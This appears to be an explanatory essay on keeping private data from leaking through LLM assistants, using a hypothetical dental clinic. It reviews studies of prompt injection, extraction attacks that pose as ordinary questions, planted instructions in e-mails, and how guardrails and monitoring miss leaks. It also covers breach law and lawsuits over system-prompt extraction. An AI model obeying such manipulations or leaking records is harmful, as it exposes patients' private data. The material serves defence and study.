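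This reasoning assumes that manipulation will sometimes work on the model itself. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data, never as a command. A language model does not separate data from commands, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact, to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, and to consider whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model.

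OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, takes a similar view of instructions written for the model. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* says that telling a model which data to withhold can help, but that the model may not comply and manipulation can get round the instruction. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises deployers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and says that decisions about who may see what "must not be delegated to the LLM". One of its examples is a hidden instruction to refuse whenever a user asks about another user, which is almost exactly the clinic's rule. The entry still recommends guardrails, because an independent system that inspects the output is better than an instruction.

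The argument has weak points. A check can judge a reply's meaning as well as its form, a deployer can notice repeated attempts and stop them, and a low leak rate may be acceptable if the data has little value. Robust Intelligence left room for a check that judges meaning when it wrote that a satisfactory guardrail should work equally well on different versions of an output that convey the same information. A guardrail that did this perfectly would defeat the argument, so it matters how close existing guardrails come.

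### Checking the reply

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, compared five checkers on text from six language models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus and DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model an invented personal detail, such as a card number or a job title, and then asked for it directly or in a way that made the model write out its reasoning first. They ran 100 trials for each of 11 kinds of detail. Although the assistant's policy was not to repeat such details, the models did so on average in 52 per cent of the direct trials and 86 per cent of the trials with reasoning.

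The checkers then had to find these leaks. The table gives the share of leaks each checker caught, averaged over the six models, and a risk-weighted F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker misses leaks or raises false alarms. The weighting counts a phone number three times as heavily as a name, and a card or social security number nine times as heavily.

| Checker | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 | Lowest F1 on any one model |
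|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 32% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Judge: o4-mini | 49% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| GLiNER2, a trained detector of names and other details | 56% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Judge: Claude Opus | 85% | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The Opus judge caught about twice as many leaks as the pattern rules, so a checker that reads for meaning can do much better than one that looks for fixed forms. Part of the gap comes from the choice of data, which included names, sexes, job titles and company names. The rules had no pattern for these, just as the clinic's number rule has no pattern that would catch a mention of a root canal.

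But even the best judge missed about one leak in seven, and Ahrend and colleagues counted only word-for-word copies as leaks. Nobody tried to deceive the checkers, which were also told what kind of detail to look for in each trial. A deployer's checker would not know this. The same judge would probably do worse against Tom Brandt, the patient who wants to know about Maria Keller's treatment.

No checker was best on every model's text. The Opus judge had F1 scores above 0.99 on text from Meta's Llama 3.3 and from Mixtral, but it scored 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1, lower than the pattern rules. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts the details in unexpected contexts. If the clinic changed its model, it could not assume that its checker would work as well as before.

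If the Opus judge misses 15 per cent of leaks and GLiNER2 misses 44 per cent, and their misses are independent, then about 7 per cent of leaks would get past both. The combined miss rate is probably higher, because both checkers had their lowest F1 scores on DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that their misses are not independent.

### Screening the question

An application can also examine the question, and block it before the model receives any records. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, developed a screen of this kind for retrieval systems. They observed that a harmless question tends to match several passages about equally well, while an attempt to extract somebody's details tends to match one passage much better than the others. Their software takes the similarity scores of the three best matches and converts them into shares *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* that add up to 1. It then calculates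 an anomaly score:

*A* = *α*(1 − *H* ÷ log 3) + *βM*, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

The entropy *H* is highest when the three shares are equal. *M* is the gap between the two best scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *α* and *β* are weights. The software blocks the question if *A* reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues tried four extraction methods, with 100 queries each, on a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. Without a defence, between 69 and 93 per cent of the queries to a Llama 2 model produced at least one identifying detail. With the screen, two of the methods produced none on any of three models. The other two methods, which adjust their queries as they go, succeeded in 3 to 5 per cent and 5 to 8 per cent of queries respectively. Against four rival defences, the more successful of these two methods succeeded in 29 to 100 per cent of queries.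 The screen is clearly better than its rivals on this test, but even a low success rate per query adds up over 100 queries, and the strongest method still obtained between 6 and 11 identifying details.

The success rate also understates the leakage. Lyu and colleagues counted a query as successful only if it produced an identifier from a list that included names, phone numbers and addresses. The strongest method extracted between 50 and 67 distinct passages containing private information, but only 5 to 8 of its queries counted as successful. At three passages per query, those could have supplied at most 24 passages, so most of the passages must have come from queries counted as failures.

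Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the screen blocks harmless questions, and that rate could be high at the clinic. When Keller asks about her own root canal, her question should match one record much better than any other, which is how the screen identifies an attack.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six extraction methods against four defences on medical conversations, the Enron e-mails, text from the Harry Potter novels and an encyclopaedia of Pokémon. One defence, which asked a language model whether each question was malicious, stopped most queries from the five methods that openly tell the RAG system to reproduce what it has retrieved. It had no effect on the sixth, IKEA, which asks questions that an ordinary user might ask.

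Another defence discarded passages that matched the question poorly. It cut one method's retrieval score, the number of distinct passages found as a share of all passages retrieved, from 60.9 to 24.0 per cent, while IKEA's score rose from 24.5 to 31.3 per cent. IKEA did not necessarily find more passages, because the defence also reduces the total retrieved, but its score shows no sign of protection. A stricter threshold reduced retrieval to almost nothing for nearly every method, but it also made the system miss many of the passages that genuine questions needed.

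IKEA obtained much less word-for-word text than the other methods because the model answered its questions in its own words. The harm depends on what the deployer wants to protect. A paraphrase of a novel reveals little if the wording is the valuable part, but a paraphrase of Keller's treatment reveals almost everything.

Qi and colleagues concluded that no single defence gives complete protection. The clinic also has a problem that better interpretation of questions cannot solve, because whether a request is proper can depend on who makes it. Keller may properly ask "What did the dentist do at Maria Keller's last visit?", but Brandt may not, and a screen that checks only the wording must treat both requests alike.

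### Instructing the model to protect data

A protective instruction does not block anything itself, but it takes almost no effort to add. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference one makes. They produced 500 pictures of sticky notes, each showing an invented detail such as a password or date of birth, and asked four models to read them, claiming that each note belonged to the user. They then repeated the test with a protective instruction in the system prompt.

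| Model | Leak rate without instruction | Leak rate with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% |

The instruction almost eliminated leaks from three models and did nothing for the fourth, Gemini. Gemini's failure seems to be specific to the artificial pictures. The instruction lowered its leak rate from 50 per cent to zero on 24 real screenshots, and from 89.6 per cent to zero when Wang and colleagues supplied the details as plain text. A deployer who had tested Gemini only on real screenshots or plain text would have considered it safe.

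The zeros also warrant caution. Wang and colleagues report the effect of the instruction for only one pretext. In a separate test without the instruction, changing the pretext moved Claude's leak rate from 86.5 to 38.5 per cent, so an attacker who tried several pretexts might also get different results with the instruction in place. Wang and colleagues also counted partial disclosures as safe and did not measure how often the instruction would stop a model from helping someone read her own note.

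The details in this experiment came from the user's own picture, while the clinic's details come from its database. The results still support OWASP's position on instructions. An instruction can prevent many leaks, but the deployer cannot tell in advance which model or kind of input it will fail on.

### Stopping repeated attempts

A deployer has more chances to notice an attack that takes many attempts. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers will probably have to refine their methods and their early failures may be visible.

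How much this helps depends on how often the clinic notices a failed attempt. Suppose each of Brandt's attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the clinic closes his account after noticing three failures. If it notices half of them, his chance of succeeding before the third is 1 − (0.495 ÷ 0.505)³, or about 6 per cent. If his questions look so ordinary that the clinic notices only one failure in 50, his chance is 1 − (0.0198 ÷ 0.0298)³, or about 71 per cent, provided he keeps trying. An attack like IKEA, which a language model could not tell from ordinary use, therefore weakens monitoring as well as screening.

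The clinic has an advantage because only its patients can log in, so each of Robust Intelligence's many automated accounts would need a dental record. An online shop that allows anonymous chat can close a conversation, but the same person can immediately open another.

Monitoring also works poorly against planted text. If an outsider manipulates the receptionist's assistant through e-mails sent to the clinic, the failed attempts appear under the receptionist's name. Closing her account would punish the victim, and the outsider could still write to another clinic. Monitoring for failed attempts would also miss an attack that succeeds the first time.

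### When a low leak rate is good enough

A receptionist can also tell a caller something she should not, and it would be unreasonable to demand that software never leak if nobody demands that of staff. A deployer can compare the expected harm from leaks with the cost of preventing them another way. An ordinary output check may be more than enough to protect the system prompt's advice on tone or an internal note about how to describe a treatment.

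Patient records are different because the harm falls on Keller, who has no say in how much risk the clinic accepts. The clinic can also prevent Brandt's attack completely by not fetching her record for him, so it gains very little by accepting even a small leak rate.

The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that checks lower the leak rate but do not bring it to zero. The further claim that data the user may not see should never reach the model is a judgement about whether preventing a leak is worth the expense of keeping the data separate. It is convincing for the clinic's records, but less so for data that would do little harm if leaked and would be expensive to separate.

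### Authorisation outside the model

The clinic would replace the assistant's single database login with permissions tied to each patient, so that ordinary software limits what the application fetches. OWASP prefers this kind of control to any decision by the model because it works the same way every time and people can inspect how it reached a result. NVIDIA gives developers the same advice.

Restricting an assistant to the records each user may read takes preparation. The application needs to know who is asking, so an assistant that lets people chat anonymously cannot use personal records. Every document in a knowledge base needs a label that shows who may read it, and somebody has to keep the labels up to date. A weekly schedule that lists 40 patients has no single owner, so the clinic must split it or withhold it. Parents need access to their children's records, and that access has to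 end at some point. Patients lose nothing by these limits, but staff may no longer be able to ask convenient questions that cover many records.

Authorisation does not determine how much of a permitted record a reply should include. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an employee who asks a document assistant how refunds work for a particular customer and also receives sensitive customer details or internal notes. Authorisation also does little to protect a collection when each user may read any one passage but nobody may copy the whole. An attacker using a method like IKEA can collect the passages one permitted question at a time, so the deployer has to limit how many questions each user can ask.

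### Removing personal data before indexing

Software usually indexes a knowledge base so that it can search the passages quickly. A deployer can remove personal data before indexing. OWASP suggests using pattern matching to find and redact confidential content before processing.

Detection is easier here than at the output. The detector processes text as staff wrote it, before a manipulated model can rephrase it. Attackers cannot repeatedly try to get past it, and a person can review its work before the assistant goes live. But any detail it misses stays in the index until somebody finds it.

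Qi and colleagues also studied SAGE, which rewrites every document and lets the application search only the rewritten versions. On the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, it protected the original text better than a protective instruction, an instruction to summarise, or a method that paraphrased only sensitive passages. Replies still scored 53.1 for similarity in meaning to the retrieved text, on a scale where a perfect copy scores 100. Some similarity is unavoidable because SAGE aims to keep the meaning, but keeping the meaning of a medical record may also keep what the patient wants to hide. Neither collection contains real people's private data, so the test does not show how well SAGE would protect such data.

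Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost about $217 and rewriting 517,000 Enron e-mails about $6,100, and that each job would take more than ten days. They consider this impractical for large collections. At the same prices per document, rewriting the clinic's 2,000 records would cost between $4 and $24, so money is not its main obstacle.

Removing personal data is hard for the clinic because its patients ask about that data. If Keller's treatment is not in the index, the assistant cannot tell Keller about it either. Removal suits documents in which personal details are incidental, such as old complaint letters that a company uses to answer questions about its refund policy. Even then, a letter without a name may describe an event so unusual that a reader can tell who wrote it.

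### Separating untrusted text from access

Planted text is dangerous when the model that reads it can also open private records. David C reports a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X, that a model processing a person's text should have only that person's permissions. An outsider can't open anything at the clinic, so the receptionist's assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads an outsider's e-mail.

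The clinic could apply this with two components. One is a model that reads the e-mail but has no access to records and cannot send anything. Ordinary software accepts only a few fixed kinds of value from it, such as a requested date and a category chosen from a list. The second component, which can open the appointment book, works from these values and never sees the e-mail. OWASP likewise recommends separate agents, each with the fewest permissions it needs, when tasks require different levels of access.

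The separation fails if the reading model can pass on a free-text summary, because the summary may contain planted instructions. Forbidding such summaries is also the design's main drawback. If Keller writes to ask whether her crown needs another visit, a good answer requires both her e-mail and her record. The clinic could have the receptionist open the record and approve the reply, but she would then do much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. David C points to two 2025 research papers on such designs but gives no figures for their drawbacks.

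Separation does not stop an outsider from sending false values, such as a request to move somebody else's appointment. It also does not protect private data in the untrusted text, as when an e-mail quotes an earlier exchange about another patient.

Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, combines these measures because each leaves gaps. It gives priority to cleaning data before it reaches the model, limiting what the model can access, and filtering its output. Robust Intelligence also called guardrails an important control once basic security is in place. An output check that misses one leak in seven is a poor defence for 2,000 records, but it is useful against a programming error that occasionally fetches the wrong record.

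### Whether better models favour the attacker

Robust Intelligence forecast in 2023 that better models would help attackers by making fewer errors.

Some later results support this. Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of the retrieved text than two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for every extraction method that told the model to copy. They attribute the difference to better instruction-following, and Zhang and colleagues explain the correlation they found across 14 models the same way. However, the four models Qi and colleagues compared all date from 2024 and differ in training as well as ability. With IKEA's ordinary questions, the stronger models leaked about as much as the weaker ones.

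Other results, however, suggest that more capable models protect data better. In Ahrend and colleagues' experiment, o3 leaked least of the six models, in 17 per cent of trials without reasoning and 64 per cent with it, against 99 per cent for Llama 3.3 with reasoning. Three models obeyed Wang and colleagues' protective instruction almost completely, which shows that the ability to follow instructions also helps the deployer. Better models are also better at detecting leaks. The Opus judge caught 85 per cent of them, while the smaller o4-mini judge caught 49 per cent.

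As forecast, better models reproduce data more accurately when a manipulation succeeds. It is still unclear whether manipulation also succeeds more often, because that depends on how providers train their models and what deployers put around them. None of these studies tested this directly by running the same attacks on successive versions of one model behind the same guardrail.

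## When a disclosure by a model is a data breach in law

If Tom Brandt gets the dental clinic's assistant to describe Maria Keller's root canal, the clinic has a leak. Whether the leak is also a data breach in law affects whether the clinic must report it to a regulator or tell Keller. California's definition of a data breach dates from 2002 and the GDPR's from 2016, before assistants like the clinic's existed, so lawyers have to apply both to language models by analogy.

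### The definition in the GDPR

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) are the main official explanation. They reissue guidelines from 2017 with little change, and their examples involve lost devices, ransomware and power failures.

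Personal data is the easiest element to establish. Information about Keller's treatment is personal data and the dental laboratory's discount is not, for the reasons given earlier.

Disclosure is unauthorised if the recipient had no authority to receive the data. Within the limits of the law, the clinic decides who has that authority. Its system prompt instructed the model to show each patient only their own record. This instruction is good evidence of the clinic's rule, even though it was a poor way to enforce it. Brandt was therefore an unauthorised recipient, while Keller would have been authorised.

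The definition covers both accidental and unlawful breaches, so the clinic does not have to work out which this was. For the clinic, the disclosure was an accident, and Brandt may have broken the law by causing it. A deployer cannot escape the definition by proving that a user tricked its model. It would also be a breach if, without any manipulation, the assistant confused two patients called Maria Keller and showed one of them the other's file.

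The EDPB divides breaches into three types. A confidentiality breach is unauthorised or accidental disclosure of, or access to, personal data. An integrity breach is unauthorised or accidental alteration of the data, and an availability breach is loss of access to the data or its destruction. Brandt caused a confidentiality breach. One incident can be of several types. If the assistant could edit records and Brandt had got it to delete the entry for Keller's penicillin allergy, the clinic would have had an integrity breach as well.

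A record leaked by a chat assistant is harder to notice than a stolen laptop, because the reply containing it looks like any other until somebody reads the log. The EDPB's view that it is relatively clear whether a confidentiality breach has occurred, compared with a loss of availability, is therefore optimistic for a chat assistant.

### Whether a system that works as built has breached security

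The words "breach of security" are harder to apply. The clinic could argue that its security never failed, because Brandt did not guess a password or exploit a programming error. The clinic had given the assistant a login that opens all 2,000 records and let patients type whatever they liked, and the model replied to what Brandt typed.

The guidelines give this argument some support. The EDPB describes every personal data breach as a type of security incident, and if every forbidden disclosure counted as a breach, the words "breach of security" would add nothing to the definition. A clinic that deliberately sold its patient list to a toothpaste company would break several rules of the GDPR, but its security would not have failed. The guidelines also state that planned maintenance is not a breach of security, even though it makes data temporarily unavailable. On this view, the clinic whose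 model disclosed the data failed in its duty to design a safe system, which is a different violation.

The opposing argument is that the clinic never chose to show Keller's record to Brandt, even though its software allowed it. An organisation that takes its data offline for maintenance does choose to do so. The GDPR requires security that protects data against unauthorised processing, so software that gives records to the wrong people is inadequate even if it runs reliably. The EDPB adds that a security incident can come from internal processing that breaches security principles, without an outside attacker. One example in the annex to its guidelines is a website host whose faulty authorisation code lets any user open any other user's account, even though the code runs as its programmers wrote it.

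The clinic's argument would also reward carelessness. If Brandt had evaded a guardrail, the clinic could hardly deny that he had got past a security measure, but a clinic without one could claim that it had no security to breach.

The argument would also apply to a recent case outside chatbots. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes how the German security firm Crissy Field examined websites built with Lovable, a tool that turns plain-language descriptions into working applications. Of 34,545 projects that used the database service Supabase, 24,664 returned records to visitors who had not logged in. The researchers sent read-only requests with the key that each page gives to every browser, so the databases worked as their owners had configured them. Some of those records may have been meant for the public, so 24,664 is not a reliable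 count of breaches. But one service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records, and the provider is very unlikely to have authorised every visitor to read them.

The clinic's argument is stronger when the deployer chose the disclosure. If the clinic decides that its assistant may tell any caller whether somebody is a patient, so that relatives can check appointments, the disclosure may well be unlawful, but the assistant is carrying out the clinic's decision. A passage in the guidelines could be read to make this a breach too, because it includes "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR" as a kind of unauthorised or unlawful processing. However, Article 4(12) refers to unauthorised disclosure, not to unlawful processing in general. Taken literally, the passage would make every violation of the GDPR a security breach.

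Many deployers will never have decided whether their model may disclose particular data. A company might load a folder of old letters into its knowledge base without noticing that some describe customers' illnesses. Its failure to prohibit disclosure is weak evidence of authorisation, because Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people.

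An organisation can also admit a breach without admitting negligence. In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that unauthorised access does not by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate. The clinic therefore has less reason to deny a breach of security.

### What regulators have decided

No data-protection authority appears to have published a decision on a chatbot that somebody manipulated into disclosing personal data. Authorities do not publish every decision, so an unpublished one may exist, but deployers have no ruling to rely on.

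The closest published decision comes from Italy. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some paying users' contact and payment details to other users at random, as CPO Magazine explains. The data-protection authority, the Garante, later fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), €320,000 of this was for failing to report the breach to the Garante, which found that it had affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI said it would appeal, according to SpaceDaily, so the decision is good evidence of how one authority interprets the law but weaker evidence of what the courts will accept.

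The Garante treated the incident as a personal data breach even though no attacker had caused it. This only partly supports treating Brandt's leak the same way, because ChatGPT had malfunctioned and the clinic's assistant had not.

Authorities can also punish the company behind a chatbot without finding a data breach. The EDPB's *AI*, a notice about the Garante's 2025 fine for the company that runs the companion chatbot Replika, lists violations of the rules on lawful processing, transparency and data protection by design, but not of the article on reporting breaches. If an authority doubted that Brandt's leak was a breach of security, it could still act against the clinic over the design of its assistant.

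### The same leak in California and under HIPAA

If the clinic had a sister practice in California with the same assistant, two American laws would also be relevant. They define a data breach differently from the GDPR and from each other.

California's notification statute, Civil Code section 1798.82, defines a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity" of personal information. Someone must therefore obtain the data, although a business must also notify people if it reasonably believes an unauthorised person has done so. Brandt can save or photograph the reply in his chat window, which probably counts as acquisition.

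The statute defines personal information much more narrowly than the GDPR does. It generally requires a person's name together with a listed item, such as a social security number, driving licence number, medical information or health insurance information. A login name with its password also counts. The statute applies only to unencrypted data, but encrypting its database does not help the practice, because the application decrypts a record before putting it in the prompt, and the reply is unencrypted.

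The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers and most health-care providers. Under its breach rule, any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules do not permit is presumed to be a breach. The insurer or provider can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to consider at least what kind of information was involved, who received it, whether that person acquired or viewed it, and how far the risk has been reduced.

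A breach under HIPAA does not require a separate failure of security, so the argument that the system worked as built has little force. The practice is not allowed to tell Brandt about Keller's treatment, whether through a manipulated model or a receptionist.

The table applies the three laws to four leaks, treating a disclosure that violates the deployer's own rules as a breach of security under the GDPR.

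| What the assistant discloses to Brandt | GDPR | California statute | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's name and her root canal | Breach | Breach: name with medical information | Presumed breach |
| Keller's name and the time of her next check-up | Breach | Doubtful: may not be medical information | Presumed breach |
| Another patient's insurance number without a name | Breach | No breach: no name | Presumed breach |
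| A customer's name and home address from an online shop | Breach | No breach: address not on the list | Law does not apply |

The third row shows a problem for guardrail design. The clinic's output check looks only for nine-digit numbers, but a number on its own is the only disclosure from the practice that clearly falls outside the California statute. The check lets through the reply about the root canal, which is a breach in all three columns.

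### Hard cases

Robust Intelligence's 2023 test was not a personal data breach under any of these laws, because the employees in its table were invented. The same is true of the clinic's own tests with planted records. If the clinic used a copy of its real database instead, everyone who read the replies would see patients' data. That would not be an unauthorised disclosure if the clinic had authorised the testers to see the data, but the clinic would need a good reason to authorise them when invented records would work.

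A successful test can still show that the live assistant has a weakness. Suppose the clinic finds and repairs a weakness that lets its assistant disclose other patients' treatments, and nothing suggests that a patient ever used it. Article 4(12) requires a breach of security "leading to" one of the listed results, so a weakness that led to none of them is not a personal data breach. The EDPB takes this approach to the website host with the faulty authorisation code. Without evidence that anyone used the fault, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, but the fault is still likely to need recording or to be a failure to comply with the duty of security.

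However, the clinic still has to look for evidence of a breach. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. The clinic could search its stored replies for the names of patients other than the one logged in, and read a sample for descriptions of other patients that do not name them. If it kept no logs, it would not know whether Brandt had already asked.

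Suppose an uninvited security researcher gets the assistant to reveal Keller's record, stops there and reports it to the clinic. The researcher had no authority to see the record. In a similar example in the guidelines, a third party who has accidentally received a customer's data tells the organisation and supplies proof, which the EDPB regards as clear evidence of a confidentiality breach. The researcher's good intentions affect how much risk Keller faces, but a breach has still happened.

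The researcher's good faith does not help in California either. The statute's exception covers employees and agents who acquire data in good faith for the business's purposes, which could include a tester hired by the practice but not a volunteer. Whether the volunteer acquired anything may depend on whether they kept a copy. Under HIPAA, the practice would have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption of a breach if the researcher had seen one record, deleted it and confirmed this in writing.

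Researchers sometimes extract more than one record. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports on an independent researcher who found that the app Chat & Ask AI had left its storage open to almost anyone. He said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and that he extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. Whatever he intended, that sample alone was a large unauthorised disclosure, so the app's operator could not treat the open storage as a weakness that nobody had used.

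The laws differ more when the disclosed data is wrong. If the assistant invents an insurance number for Keller, that is a confidentiality breach only if the reply also confirms that she is a patient, and an integrity breach only if the assistant writes the number into her record. The clinic may still have violated the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate.

If the number belongs to another patient, the GDPR's definition fits, because the clinic can look up the owner. The Californian practice would probably have no breach to report, because Keller's name appears with a number that is not hers and the other patient's name does not appear. Notifying the other patient would still be reasonable, since Brandt now has a working insurance number.

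In the last case, the clinic's bookkeeper asks a staff assistant about an unpaid invoice and receives Keller's treatment notes, which only the dental staff may read. This is a confidentiality breach under the GDPR because the bookkeeper is not authorised to receive the notes, even though he works there. California's exception for good-faith acquisition by employees would probably cover him, as long as he did not use the notes or pass them on. HIPAA has an exception for unintentional access in good faith by someone acting within the scope of their authority, and a bookkeeper looking up an invoice has a good claim to it.

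Neither exception would protect the practice if the bookkeeper had manipulated the assistant to read about his neighbour. The question is harder if the practice never set any roles and gave every employee's assistant access to everything. The bookkeeper would then argue that nobody had told him the notes were off limits. A court could look to professional rules on medical confidentiality, but the practice would have made its own case much harder to prove.

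### A leak without manipulation

Much larger disclosures of chat data have happened without anyone deceiving a model. In October 2026, Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reported that 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, had left a cloud storage area open to the public. It contained 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs with users' messages and the models' replies. Some logs contained birth dates, home addresses and contact details that users had probably typed.

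Cybernews found the storage in early August, and Univerads Technology, the Hong Kong company behind 302.ai, closed it about a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. The company did not reply to the researchers. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had copied the files but noted that others could have found them as its own team did.

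A guardrail would have made no difference, because whoever opened the storage read the files directly. It also would not have been enough for 302.ai's business customers to protect their own assistants. Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. This is a reason for the clinic to ask where its model provider and any company in between store conversations. The clinic's own chat logs need the same protection as its patient database, because they contain whatever the assistant has told patients and the clinic has to keep them to detect people like Brandt.

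The legal analysis is easier than for Brandt's leak, assuming the GDPR applies to the company, which depends on matters such as whether it offers its service to people in the EU. Nobody plausibly authorised the public to read customers' conversations. The GDPR's definition of processing includes "making available" among the forms of disclosure, so there is a good argument that leaving the files open was a disclosure even before anyone looked. The argument is weaker for a chatbot with an undiscovered weakness, because its records stay in the database until somebody gets the model to reveal them. Whether exposure alone counts as disclosure hardly matters in 302.ai's case, because the researchers opened the files without authority.

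Because California's law requires acquisition, its application to the period before the discovery is less certain. Without records of who downloaded what, the company would have to judge whether it was reasonable to believe that an unauthorised person had obtained names together with information listed in the statute.

### Proprietary information and trade secrets

If the assistant tells Brandt about the laboratory's 30 per cent discount, the clinic has not had a personal data breach and has no general duty to report the disclosure, although its contract with the laboratory may require it to. The clinic's main legal protection is trade-secret law, which can give the owner of a secret a claim against the person who took it.

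In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, which includes acquiring the secret by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation and espionage but not reverse engineering. A 2016 EU directive defines trade secrets similarly. It treats unauthorised access as unlawful and generally allows people to study and test a publicly available product.

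Neither text makes clear whether someone who manipulates a chatbot is spying on its owner or testing a public product. A group of US lawsuits seemed likely to provide an answer.

OpenEvidence offers an AI assistant that answers medical questions, free to health-care providers and, with limits, to the public. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in the federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that they had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to obtain its system prompt, which it claimed as a trade secret, and build a copycat product. It also claimed computer fraud, violation of copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls, breach of contract and unfair competition.

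Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a very different account. It describes a single 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the assistant responded to the disputed questions by saying, in varying words, that they were outside its scope. Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had registered under his real name but with an invalid US provider number, because Canadian doctors do not have US numbers. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's staff had done much the same to test Pathway's product. These are one party's claims, and no court has decided which account is right.

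Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not identified the secret in its trade-secret claim, because it described the system prompt with metaphors such as "brain" and "blueprint" but did not show the text to the court, even under seal. Some companies, such as Anthropic, publish their system prompts, so a prompt is not automatically secret. Pathway also argued that the statute requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, and that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts.

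The argument about attempts is strong when the owner wants damages for a secret it still has. It is weaker when the owner wants to prevent the next attempt, because the Act allows courts to issue injunctions against threatened misappropriation. Oddly, the argument also makes it harder for the owner to sue for misappropriation the better a guardrail works, because the attacker obtains less.

Pathway argued that the computer-fraud law does not cover a website that anyone can use without a password. This resembles the clinic's argument that a system which works as built has not suffered a breach, but Pathway's argument favours the person who asked the questions, while the clinic's would favour the company that answered them.

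The court never ruled on Pathway's motion. Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, bought Pathway in 2025, and OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct. OpenEvidence therefore withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025 but kept the right to pursue the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled its third suit, against Veracity Health, about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

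In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim after Doximity moved to dismiss it. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed the claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to continue, along with Doximity's counterclaims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*. He decided only that the claims were plausible enough to proceed. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, concludes from the case that developers need strong terms of use as well as technical access controls and trade-secret protection. It also notes that the dropped claim left open whether prompt injection is an improper means of obtaining a secret.

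The remaining dispute is now over too. On 15 October 2026 OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). The next day they asked the court to dismiss all claims and counterclaims permanently, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). OpenEvidence and Doximity's allegations against each other included corporate espionage, the impersonation of doctors and harassment (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). None of the three lawsuits produced a ruling on whether a system prompt is a trade secret or whether a person who extracts one by manipulation has misappropriated it.

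Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that she had been expecting a case in which one competitor accused another of extracting secrets from an AI system. Gershenson and Pope (2026) point out in *Will AI Upend IP?* that courts usually give a product's visible features much less protection than its hidden workings. A system prompt is hidden, but it becomes visible if the chatbot repeats it to anyone who asks in the right way. The more easily people can extract the prompt, the stronger the argument that they can readily discover it by proper means.

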